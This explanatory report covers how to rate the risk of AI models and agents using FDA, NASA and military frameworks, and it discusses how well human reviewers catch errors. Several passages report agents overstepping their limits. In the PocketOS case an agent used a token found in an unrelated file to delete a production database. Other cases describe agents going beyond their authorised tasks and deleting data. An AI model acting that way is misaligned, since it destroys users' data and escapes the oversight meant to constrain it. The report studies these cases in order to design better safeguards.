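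An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to giving a catch rate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. If we treat the lower figures as catch rates, a system with a 5 per cent error rate would leave about 4 per cent of outputs wrong after review by an inexperienced reviewer and 2.7 per cent after review by a very experienced one. These estimates are rough because some of the wrong ratings would have been the radiologists' own mistakes.

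Explanations may do little to protect users from biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

The evidence is mixed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and a pathologist did worse by adopting its wrong answer in only 12 of them. The other 108 include cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so the pathologists did not catch all of those errors. Even so, the model was rarely wrong, and it rarely misled specialists who examined the original slides. The radiologists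 could also examine the original images, so access to the source does not guarantee that specialists will reliably catch a model's errors.

People who supervise agents have a harder job, because an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This figure alone proves little, since most of the actions are probably harmless.

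Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If 5 per cent of an agent's outputs were wrong, a reviewer who caught only 5 per cent of those errors would leave 4.75 per cent of all outputs wrong.

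This result may somewhat overstate the weakness of manual review. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in this result. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than many real mistakes would be.

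Weak review matters more for agents because errors accumulate over a run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Without review, about 18 per cent of runs would contain at least one error. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors cuts this only to about 16 per cent, and one who catches 60 per cent cuts it to about 8 per cent.

Many users also turn the approvals off. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Requests may therefore go through without a human decision, even at a company that relies on one for each request.

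Experienced users also supervise Claude Code by interrupting it, which they did in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but many interruptions are unrelated to catching harmful actions. In 17 per cent of cases, for instance, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Oversight may work better if people are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although nobody has shown that they rejected the right ones.

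### Testing the person and the system together

The trials that *AI Consilium* summarises show why FDA advises companies to test the person and the model as a team. In one trial, GPT-4 performed well alone, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on patient-care tasks, but doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the doctors and the model separately.

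The most direct test for an agent is to plant known errors in the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. The company should plant some of them late in long sessions, given how far the catch rate fell in Anthropic's experiment. It also needs to plant a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 69 per cent.

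The seven-step method has no obvious place for the catch rate. FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk management tools include detectability, the ability to detect a harm. Its own rating uses only influence and consequence, so the catch rate can affect the risk level only through the judgement about influence. A company that wants to rate influence lower because people review the output should have to show what share of errors the reviewers catch, just as it would have to show that its batch measurements work.

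### FDA's activity axis

In August 2026, FDA's device centre suggested a different starting point. Its discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices rates software by what it does instead of by its share of the evidence. Crowell & Moring sets out the four positions on the activity axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score.
2. Action-directing information, such as firm advice to seek emergency care.
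3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Action here includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a medicine or starting a set of clinical orders. A second axis covers the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause.

Risk depends on both axes. Innolitics reports that advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low risk, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks as high risk, although the software only gives information in both cases. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that taking action does not automatically put a function in the highest-risk category.

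*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, with activity standing in for probability. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. Activity is only a rough proxy, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the remaining oversight works.

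Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the new grid conceptually similar to FDA's 2025 matrix. A system can still rate quite differently on the influence and activity axes, as the table shows. FDA has rated only the first system for influence, and it wrote the activity axis for medical devices, so the other entries are illustrations.

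| System | Model influence | Position on the activity axis |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A model, used alone | High | Action-directing information |
| Drug A model, used with an independent blood test | Lower | Action-directing information |
| Triage agent, with specialists reading every report | Low for reporting decisions | Supervised action |
| Drug A agent that cancels beds before anyone looks | High | Fully autonomous action |

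One practical advantage of activity is that a regulator can largely determine it from a product's design, whereas the other evidence available may differ in every hospital that buys the product. Activity also suits agents, because the scale includes taking action, and it distinguishes a model that recommends cancelling a bed from an agent that cancels it.

The main drawback of the activity axis is that it gives no credit for independent evidence. Adding the blood test makes the Drug A model much safer to rely on but does not change its position on the axis. The triage agent ranks above the Drug A model there because it acts, even though a wrong output from the model is far more likely to go uncorrected.

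FDA partly makes up for this elsewhere in the grid. According to Crowell & Moring, it is considering placing measurement and signal-processing functions higher on the consequence axis because users often cannot verify their outputs. Innolitics reports a similar idea for software that patients use directly. But whether users can check an output bears on the model's influence more than on the severity of harm, and in its 2025 draft FDA tells companies to rate consequence independently of the model. The two documents therefore define consequence differently, and a company that used both could count the same weakness twice or not at all.

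The third position, "supervised", is also too broad. It could mean that a doctor reviews each prescription against the patient's record, or that a user who has already clicked through 50 requests approves the next one. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA asks separately whether agents that offer fewer opportunities for human review need additional evaluation. The experiments on automation bias suggest that FDA should also ask how well people use the opportunities they have.

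### Grading software by its control over hazards

The US Department of Defense confronted a related problem much earlier. Its safety standard MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 for military systems such as aircraft and weapons, normally rates a hazard by its severity and probability. It treats software differently because engineers can rarely estimate the probability that a particular software function will fail. They combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hazard, using five categories:

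1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hazardous hardware, and no planned safeguard can detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene. This category also includes software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands that another system or a person must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and each hazard has several independent safeguards.
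4. **Influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

The same program could belong in category 1 or category 2, depending on what engineers have built around it. The standard therefore captures some information that FDA's activity axis loses. It also ranks some software that only displays information alongside software that acts. An alarm that warns a pilot to pull up does not fly the aircraft, but if it fails to sound, there may be no time for anyone to notice the failure.

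The categories transfer to agents only in part. They concern hardware, so an engineer would have to extend them to actions such as deleting records or paying invoices. They also depend on engineers having identified each hazard and planned a safeguard for it. A company can do this for the triage agent, which has a short list of permissions, but can hardly do it for a general assistant that accepts any request. Finally, the categories reflect whether a safeguard exists and has time to work, but not how often it succeeds. A coding agent that pauses for approval might qualify for category 3 if the company counted the user as one of the safeguards, even when that user approves everything.

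### Whether full autonomy makes influence irrelevant

Model influence is arguably not a useful measure for agents that act without any approval. FDA rates influence as high when a model alone determines the decision. A fully autonomous agent always meets this criterion, because it acts before anybody can weigh its judgement against other evidence. Every such agent would therefore have maximum influence, and decision consequence alone would set its risk level.

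The way agents gather evidence supports this argument. The Drug A agent looks up the laboratory results itself. If it opens the wrong participant's record, ordering more laboratory tests will not help, because the results reach the decision only through the agent. The tests are then several inputs to one source of evidence, not separate sources. MIL-STD-882E also lends some support, because it requires the same top level of scrutiny in categories 1 and 2 for hazards that could be catastrophic. A safeguard with time to intervene therefore does not by itself reduce the scrutiny required.

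If the argument is right, companies could no longer lower an agent's risk by adding other evidence to the decision, which is usually the easiest remedy for them. They would have to limit the damage the agent can do or gather more proof that it works.

However, an agent can act without human approval and still be subject to a check. Suppose the hospital's booking system refuses to cancel a bed unless the laboratory's own database shows a result below a set limit for that participant. No person approves the cancellation, so the agent is as autonomous as before, but its judgement alone no longer determines whether the bed is cancelled. If the agent wrongly judges 5 of every 100 high-risk participants to be safe and the booking system blocks 90% of those cancellations, 0.5 in 100 lose their beds by mistake. The calculation is the same as for a human reviewer, but fatigue does not make a fixed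 rule less reliable after 50 requests.

A delay can also reduce the model's influence. The hospital could hold every cancellation for an hour while a nurse checks the list, though this helps only to the extent that the nurse catches errors. Limits on the size of an action affect decision consequence more than model influence. For example, UpDoc's default cap on changes in insulin dose reduces the harm a wrong instruction can do, but not the chance that a wrong instruction within the cap goes through.

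An outside check reduces the agent's influence only if it is independent of the agent. The booking system has to read the laboratory's database directly, because a result that the agent copied into a form could contain a mistake by the agent. The agent's permissions must also prevent it from changing the limit or cancelling the bed by another route.

The argument therefore holds only for an agent that nothing can stop. To find out whether the booking system can stop its agent, a company can send deliberately mistaken cancellations through the agent's account and count how many the system blocks. Until it has done so, it has no good basis for rating the agent's influence below high.

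## Decision consequence when an agent acts

Decision consequence, the other half of model risk, is the harm that a wrong decision would cause. FDA tells companies to judge it from the question of interest alone, as if they had not yet chosen a way to answer it.

### Why the rating leaves the model out

The rating covers the probability of harm as well as its severity. Because companies leave the model out of the rating, this must be the probability of harm once the decision is wrong. Suppose one in ten high-risk participants in the Drug A trial has the life-threatening reaction. A high-risk participant whom the sponsor wrongly sends home then has a one in ten chance of having the reaction away from the hospital. That chance depends on the drug and the participants, so a more accurate model would not change it.

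Some risk management tools also consider detectability. An underfilled vial of Drug B, for example, might go unnoticed until a nurse tries to draw up the last dose.

Leaving the model out of the consequence rating stops a developer from lowering that rating by understating the model's role. The sponsor of Drug A could call its model a support tool that gives a preliminary indication, but a participant who had the reaction at home would be in just as much danger. The rule also stops companies from counting one safeguard twice. The batch measurements for Drug B already lower the model's influence. If they also lowered the consequence, a single test could reduce the model risk from medium to low.

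### Harm outside the question

The rule assumes that harm comes from a wrong answer to a known question. This is true for Drug A. The sponsor can send home someone who needed monitoring or keep in hospital someone who didn't need it, and it can list both mistakes before building the model.

An agent can do harm even when its answer is correct. The agent that arranges monitoring for Drug A might correctly sort every participant by risk, then cancel the beds of a different trial or email one participant's laboratory results to another participant. A rating based only on the consequences of misjudging who is at low risk would not cover either harm.

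*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for this kind of harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends a second file to the first, renumbers the lines and can safely run more than once. An agent met the last requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked for. The merged file was correct, so the agent passed an ordinary test of the task. Across 150 tasks, leading agents completed 95 per cent on average, but only 37 per cent without causing the particular harm the researchers were checking for. This result shows that completing a task is poor evidence that nothing else went wrong. It does not measure how common such harm is in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused the harm.

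In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports of agent incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. Of the 72 eligible incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. In the incidents without an attacker, the agent was typically doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

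### The PocketOS deletion

News reports of these incidents can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is better documented than most, because both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts.

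Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the founder's account of an incident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

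The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single command to delete the volume, which held the live production database. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

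The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the latest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The loss was temporary. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also kept backups at another site, although the deletion had made backups look unavailable on its dashboard. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with him.

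The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

The question of interest was roughly "What change will make the staging environment work again?" A wrong answer would have left a test system broken and wasted some of a developer's time, so the consequence is low when rated from the task. It is high when rated from the permissions, because the agent could delete the records that all of PocketOS's customers needed to trade.

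Only the rating based on permissions would have shown the company the risk, but somebody would have had to know about the token. PocketOS had not meant to give the agent this access, so a list of intended permissions would have left it out. To rate the agent correctly, the company would have had to search the machine for credentials, as the agent did.

There was a similar gap in an earlier incident at DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev recounts that he was moving a website to a new host when an agent's command wiped the course platform's live infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traced this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev later got the database back.

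### Rating the worst permitted action

One fix is to rate the consequence by the most harmful action the agent's permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, supports the idea behind this. It states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

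This departs from the letter of FDA's rule, because permissions are part of the context of use, which companies are supposed to leave out of the rating, but it serves the same purpose. A developer can lower the rating only by removing access, not by writing a modest description, and an outsider can check that the access was removed. The rating also doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

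The rating should give credit only for limits that the system enforces. According to Crane, PocketOS had given its agent rules against destructive commands. Wang and colleagues describe an email assistant that a user had told only to suggest deletions. The assistant shortened its working record of the conversation, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Written instructions can make harm less likely, but they do not reduce the worst possible harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code went beyond its authorised task in 17.1 per cent of runs without a statement of what it was allowed to do, and in none of the matching runs with one.

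The main drawback of this fix is that it stops distinguishing between agents. A coding agent that can run any command on a developer's laptop can damage everything the laptop can reach, so it gets the top rating whether it is correcting a spelling mistake or moving a database. Companies would then have to gather the most demanding evidence for trivial jobs, and many would probably ignore the rating. They could instead run the agent in an isolated environment without live credentials, which is good practice anyway. However, a company can't remove the dangerous permission from an agent whose job is to pay invoices, though it can cap each payment and the daily total.

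Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can both read medical records and send email can leak the records, but an agent with only one of those permissions can't. The assessor therefore has to consider combinations, which multiply quickly with the number of permissions.

For the agent that triages side-effect reports, the consequence rating based on its permissions is close to the one based on its task. With its few permissions, the agent could at worst put urgent reports in the routine queue, where some might wait three working days, or fail to tell somebody to seek urgent care. Both errors could be serious, but both are errors in the triage itself. By limiting the agent's permissions, the company has kept the possible harm within the scope of the question being assessed.

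### Rating each type of action

A company could instead rate each type of action separately, so that reading a file counts as minor and deleting a volume as severe. It could then require strong evidence only for the dangerous actions, or have a person approve them. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a scoring system of this kind.

The AURA framework scores an action on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. Each dimension gets a risk between 0 and 1, averaged over the contexts that apply, and a weight for its importance. The overall score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

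γ = 100 × Σ(u_d × s_d) ÷ Σu_d

Here s_d is the action's risk on dimension d, and u_d is that dimension's weight. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample thresholds. An action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person. In their example, a web agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted site to open an account. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity.

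The table below applies the method to the PocketOS deletion. The scores are invented and the five dimensions have equal weight. One column treats the volume as test data, and the other treats it as the live database.

| Dimension | Volume holds test data | Volume holds live data |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Autonomy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reversibility | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cascading impact | 0.1 | 1.0 |
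| Privacy | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Overall score** | **36** | **70** |

The method sends the deletion to a person if it has the right information, but gives it only a medium score if the information is wrong. When Crane asked why it had made the deletion, the agent replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But if this one is correct, the same mistake would have lowered the AURA score, because AURA can run inside the agent and use a language model to interpret the context. The score would be more trustworthy if separate software looked up what the volume contained.

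Averaging also makes the score depend on which dimensions the assessor includes. If the assessor added two on which deleting live data scores zero, such as fairness and sustainability, the deletion's score would fall from 70 to 50. The deletion would be just as harmful but would no longer go to a person automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this problem by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. On their scale from 0 to 100, the seven scores would give 89, a strong sign that a few dimensions account for most of the risk. A simpler solution is to let a very high score for irreversibility override the average.

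Some harmful actions also look ordinary. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a bug-fixing task in which the project's tests shared a database with the live site, so running the tests, as any careful programmer would, wiped the live table. Current models wiped the table in about half of the sessions, but no data was lost in 15 control sessions where the tests used a temporary database. The rebuilt version can't prove what happened inside Replit, but it shows that a company could reasonably rate running the tests as harmless and still lose its data.

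### Rating the expected harm over a run

The third repair is to rate a whole run. The assessor lists the harms that could occur, multiplies the chance of each by its size and adds up the results:

expected harm per run = Σ(chance of each harm in a run × size of that harm)

Suppose a coding agent wastes $50 of a developer's time in one run out of ten and destroys a database worth $300,000 in one run out of 100,000. The expected harm per run is $5 from wasted time plus $3 from lost data, or $8. Calculating expected harm per run includes harm that nobody asked about, accounts for runs with many steps, and distinguishes an agent that almost never deletes a database from one that does so regularly.

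The result depends heavily on the probability of the rarest outcome. If the agent destroys the database in one run out of 10,000, the expected harm rises from $8 to $35. A company would need tens of thousands of realistic runs to tell these rates apart, and a small test provides almost no evidence about them. Wang and colleagues calculate that 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 20 per cent.

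A company can't safely use the probabilities from another deployment either. Qu and colleagues gave harmless requests to four coding products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on which product it was running in. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt agents into doing too much, so everyday rates may be lower, but the differences between products are still large.

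Using expected harm also loses the independence that FDA wanted, because the chance of each harm depends on how the agent behaves. The company would need evidence about the agent to decide how much evidence to gather. A developer could lower the rating by assuming a small probability of harm, much as it might once have understated the model's role.

Rating an agent by its worst permitted action is probably the best of the three repairs to start with, because a company can do it before running any tests. If the rating is high, the company can remove permissions and rate the agent again. Separate ratings for each type of action are useful when the job requires dangerous permissions. Expected harm works best for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

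### Reversibility and delay before detection

All three repairs require rating how bad a harm is, which depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) rated 547 failures reported by users of coding tools. Their top score, 5, is for immediate and irreversible harm, and 4 is for severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work. They scored 326 of the failures 4 or 5. Users are more likely to report serious failures than trivial ones, so this share is weak evidence of how severe agents' failures are in general.

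On this scale, the PocketOS deletion looked like a 5 on Saturday and a 4 on Sunday, after a backup turned up that Crane had not known he could count on. A company that rates consequence before deployment should therefore factor in only recovery methods it has tested.

Reversibility can also depend on the route by which an agent acts. According to Abdelwahab, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and had no undo. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. The delay lowers decision consequence in FDA's sense, because it limits the harm from a mistaken deletion whether an agent or an engineer made it. Other actions, such as sending a patient's medical record to a stranger, cannot be undone.

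An undo period is useful only if somebody notices the problem before it ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If the agent had deleted a little-used volume at 4 p.m. on Friday and nobody had looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours would have passed and the 48-hour undo period would have expired.

A modest mistake can become expensive when it goes unnoticed. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A spending alert in the first month would have kept the bill to roughly $400. The rating for agents should therefore explicitly include detectability, especially since people have little reason to look for damage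 when a task appears to have succeeded.

### Small harms on a large scale

A rating for each decision also leaves out how many decisions there will be. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about their bills, and in 5 of every 100 runs it gives a wrong answer that costs the customer $20. Over a million runs, the total is:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × $20 = $1,000,000

Suppose another company's agent destroys a database once, costing $400,000. Rating each decision separately gives the billing agent a low consequence and the database agent a high one, even though the billing agent has done two and a half times as much financial damage.

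Conventional models have this problem too, since a camera can inspect a million vials. FDA's approach suits Drug A because a trial has a limited number of participants and any wrong decision could kill one of them. Agents can make very large numbers of decisions in work that people used to do one case at a time, and every copy of an agent may make the same mistake.

Delay also costs more at scale. At 10,000 runs a day, the billing agent would cost customers $10,000 a day. If the company checked a sample of answers every week and fixed the fault at once, the loss would be at most about $70,000, but it could reach $900,000 if the company checked only every 90 days.

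Adding up harms this way has limits. Fifty thousand losses of $20 are arguably less bad than one family business going bankrupt, even if they add up to more money, and it is far from obvious that any number of them equals a death. A company should therefore rate severe and irreversible harms separately, however rare they are. For smaller harms of the same kind, it can state in the context of use how many runs it expects between checks and rate the total harm over that period. A billing agent that handles 70,000 questions between weekly checks would then have a consequence of $70,000 instead of $20.

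## Combining influence and consequence into a risk level

A company rates a model's influence and the decision's consequence, then combines the two ratings into one level of model risk. FDA does this with a matrix that has influence on one axis and consequence on the other. The risk rises from low to high as either increases.

The company rates model influence and decision consequence independently so that it does not count one safeguard twice. FDA does not define low, medium or high, so experts have to judge where a model falls. FDA's two worked examples cover only two combinations. High influence with high consequence gives high risk (Drug A), and low influence with high consequence gives medium risk (Drug B).

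### Three ways to combine the ratings

*Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) applies ASME's V&V 40 standard with a grid that rates risk from 1 to 5, where 3 is medium and 5 is high.

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

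This grid treats influence and consequence as interchangeable, since swapping the two ratings never changes the result. NASA uses five levels for each rating and three colours for the result:

| Model influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
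| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models rated red are clear candidates for NASA's full standard, managers decide whether to apply it to those rated yellow, and those rated green have no pressing need for it.

NASA also defines the levels. Influence is "controlling" if the model supplies the only information for the decision, and "moderate" if the model and real observations carry about equal weight. For harm to people, a minor consequence is an injury that needs first aid, and a catastrophic one is permanent disability or death. These definitions leave less to judgement than FDA's labels, which are not defined, although NASA lets each programme adjust the levels and the matrix.

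In NASA's matrix, a model that is the only evidence for a trivial decision is green, but a model with negligible influence on a catastrophic decision is yellow, so somebody has to consider whether the standard should apply. This difference is sensible because people could die if the assessor has underestimated the model's influence on a catastrophic decision, whereas a similar mistake about a trivial decision would do almost no harm.

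Drug regulators have also agreed on a method that uses no matrix. It is set out in the M15 guideline, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, adopted on 29 January 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the final text differs little from the November 2024 draft. The guideline took effect in the European Union in July, and FDA has issued it as final guidance in the United States.

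EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) covers models that combine data and existing knowledge to produce evidence about a drug. It calls decision consequence the "consequence of wrong decision" and defines model influence as the intended weight of the model's results. Companies rate both as low, medium or high and must justify each rating. The risk is low if both ratings are low and high if both are high. If the ratings differ, the more influential factor may determine the risk, and the company explains why.

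Under this rule, the maker of Drug B could rate the camera system as high risk by arguing that a medication error matters more than anything else, or as low risk by arguing that the batch measurements matter more. FDA's matrix rates it as medium risk. The M15 rule requires companies to show their reasoning, but two companies with identical ratings can still reach different risk levels. This could cause problems in practice because M15 lists machine learning among its methods, so an AI model that predicts how patients respond to different doses could fall under both M15 and FDA's 2025 draft.

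M15 also rates model impact, which is how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. This rating does not affect model risk. A company that replaces a customary study with a simulation would therefore have good reason to talk to regulators early, even if a wrong decision would do little harm.

### How model risk differs from risk in ISO 14971

Under the device standard ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Influence is not a probability of harm, so a company can't simply copy a model risk rating into its ISO 14971 file. The relationship is easier to see if the expected harm from one use of a model is written as a product:

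expected harm = chance that the model is wrong × chance that its error leads to a wrong decision × expected harm from a wrong decision

Influence corresponds roughly to the second factor and consequence to the third. Model risk omits the first factor, the chance that the model is wrong, because the company has not yet gathered the evidence needed to estimate it.

Suppose the Drug A model wrongly sends home 5 of every 100 high-risk participants, and one in ten of those has the reaction. Then 5 in every 1,000 high-risk participants have a life-threatening reaction away from the hospital. A better model that wrongly sends home 1 in 100 would cut this to 1 in 1,000. The probability of harm, and so the risk under ISO 14971, would fall to a fifth, but model risk would be high for both because it depends on how much each error matters. The company then gathers evidence to show that errors are rare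 enough.

### One blood pump, two uses

Morrison and colleagues published the best-known worked example of the V&V 40 method in 2019. Goodin, one of the co-authors, retells it in a chapter with Taskin. The example concerns a centrifugal pump, which moves blood with a spinning impeller. The impeller can tear red blood cells, which is called hemolysis. A simulation estimates the damage from the stress on the blood and how long the blood is under it. The question of interest is whether the pump's hemolysis is acceptable for its intended use.

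In the first use, the pump supports a patient during heart surgery. The simulation identified the two combinations of blood flow and impeller speed likely to do the most damage, and laboratory tests then measured hemolysis at those settings. Because the tests supplied direct evidence, the simulation had less influence than it would have had alone. The pump also runs outside the body for a few hours, so staff can deal with a problem more easily than with an implant. Both facts point to a lower model risk.

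In the second use, the pump is implanted to help a failing heart and has to work at flows of 2 to 6 litres a minute and speeds of 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The simulation had to predict hemolysis at two further extreme settings for which no laboratory data existed. Its influence was high because the safety judgement at those settings relied on it alone. The consequence was also high, because a patient whose pump damaged too much blood might need surgery or a replacement. The model risk was therefore high.

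The high rating required extensive evidence. The researchers checked the hemolysis calculation against published benchmarks and estimated the numerical error in the flow and hemolysis results. They compared the simulated flow with measurements in a blood-like fluid, and the simulated hemolysis with tests on pig or human blood. They repeated each test five times at each of three settings. They also calculated the uncertainty in the results that came from uncertain inputs, such as the flow rate and impeller speed. They based the limit for acceptable hemolysis on a pump already on the market.

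The simulation passed only in part:

| Setting | Laboratory data? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hemolysis acceptable |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | Hemolysis may exceed the limit, given the uncertainty |
| 4 | No | Hemolysis acceptable, if the simulation's error is similar to that at setting 1 |
| 5 | No | Simulation not credible enough to decide |

The researchers concluded that the simulation was not credible across the pump's whole range and that the pump needed more evidence, such as animal tests or a direct comparison with a marketed pump. The hemolysis figures were hypothetical, so the example demonstrates the method but can't be used to judge the safety of a real pump. The conclusion about setting 4 is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the simulation is about as accurate at an untested setting as at a tested one.

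In this example, the risk level required the researchers to do demanding work, but the conclusion came from comparing the results and their uncertainty with the hemolysis limit. A company in this position could improve the simulation or test the pump at setting 5. Testing the pump would also lower the simulation's influence, because the decision would no longer rest on the simulation alone.

Goodin and Taskin also describe a medium-risk case, from *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, in which engineers use a simulation of blood flow in the heart to help choose a pump speed. The consequence is high because a badly chosen speed could cause clots or death, but the influence is low because animal tests and clinical trials will follow. The researchers ran six validation experiments, and the simulation met the goals for medium risk without earning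 the top score on every factor. It matched the experiments least well at high pump speed. For decisions that affect safety more directly, it would need top scores.

### Whether assessors would agree

Neither FDA nor EMA cites a study of how often two assessors give the same model the same rating. Published examples suggest that assessors use different scales. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* assesses two uses of one simulation of the plates that surgeons fix to broken ribs. In the first, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change, and its influence is high. In the second, the company also runs physical tests and relies mainly on them, but the simulation's influence is still medium. FDA rated the Drug B camera's influence low when the manufacturer measured only a sample from each batch. Under NASA's definitions, a simulation that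 adds limited support to real observations would have "minor" influence, one level below moderate.

None of these ratings is plainly wrong, but a company could pick whichever precedent suits it. Disagreements about influence and consequence also compound. If two assessors agree on influence 80 per cent of the time and on consequence 80 per cent of the time, and these agreements are independent, they agree on both only 64 per cent of the time. They will sometimes still reach the same risk level from different ratings. A company can measure agreement by asking two teams to rate the same ten or twenty uses without conferring.

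### The case against risk matrices

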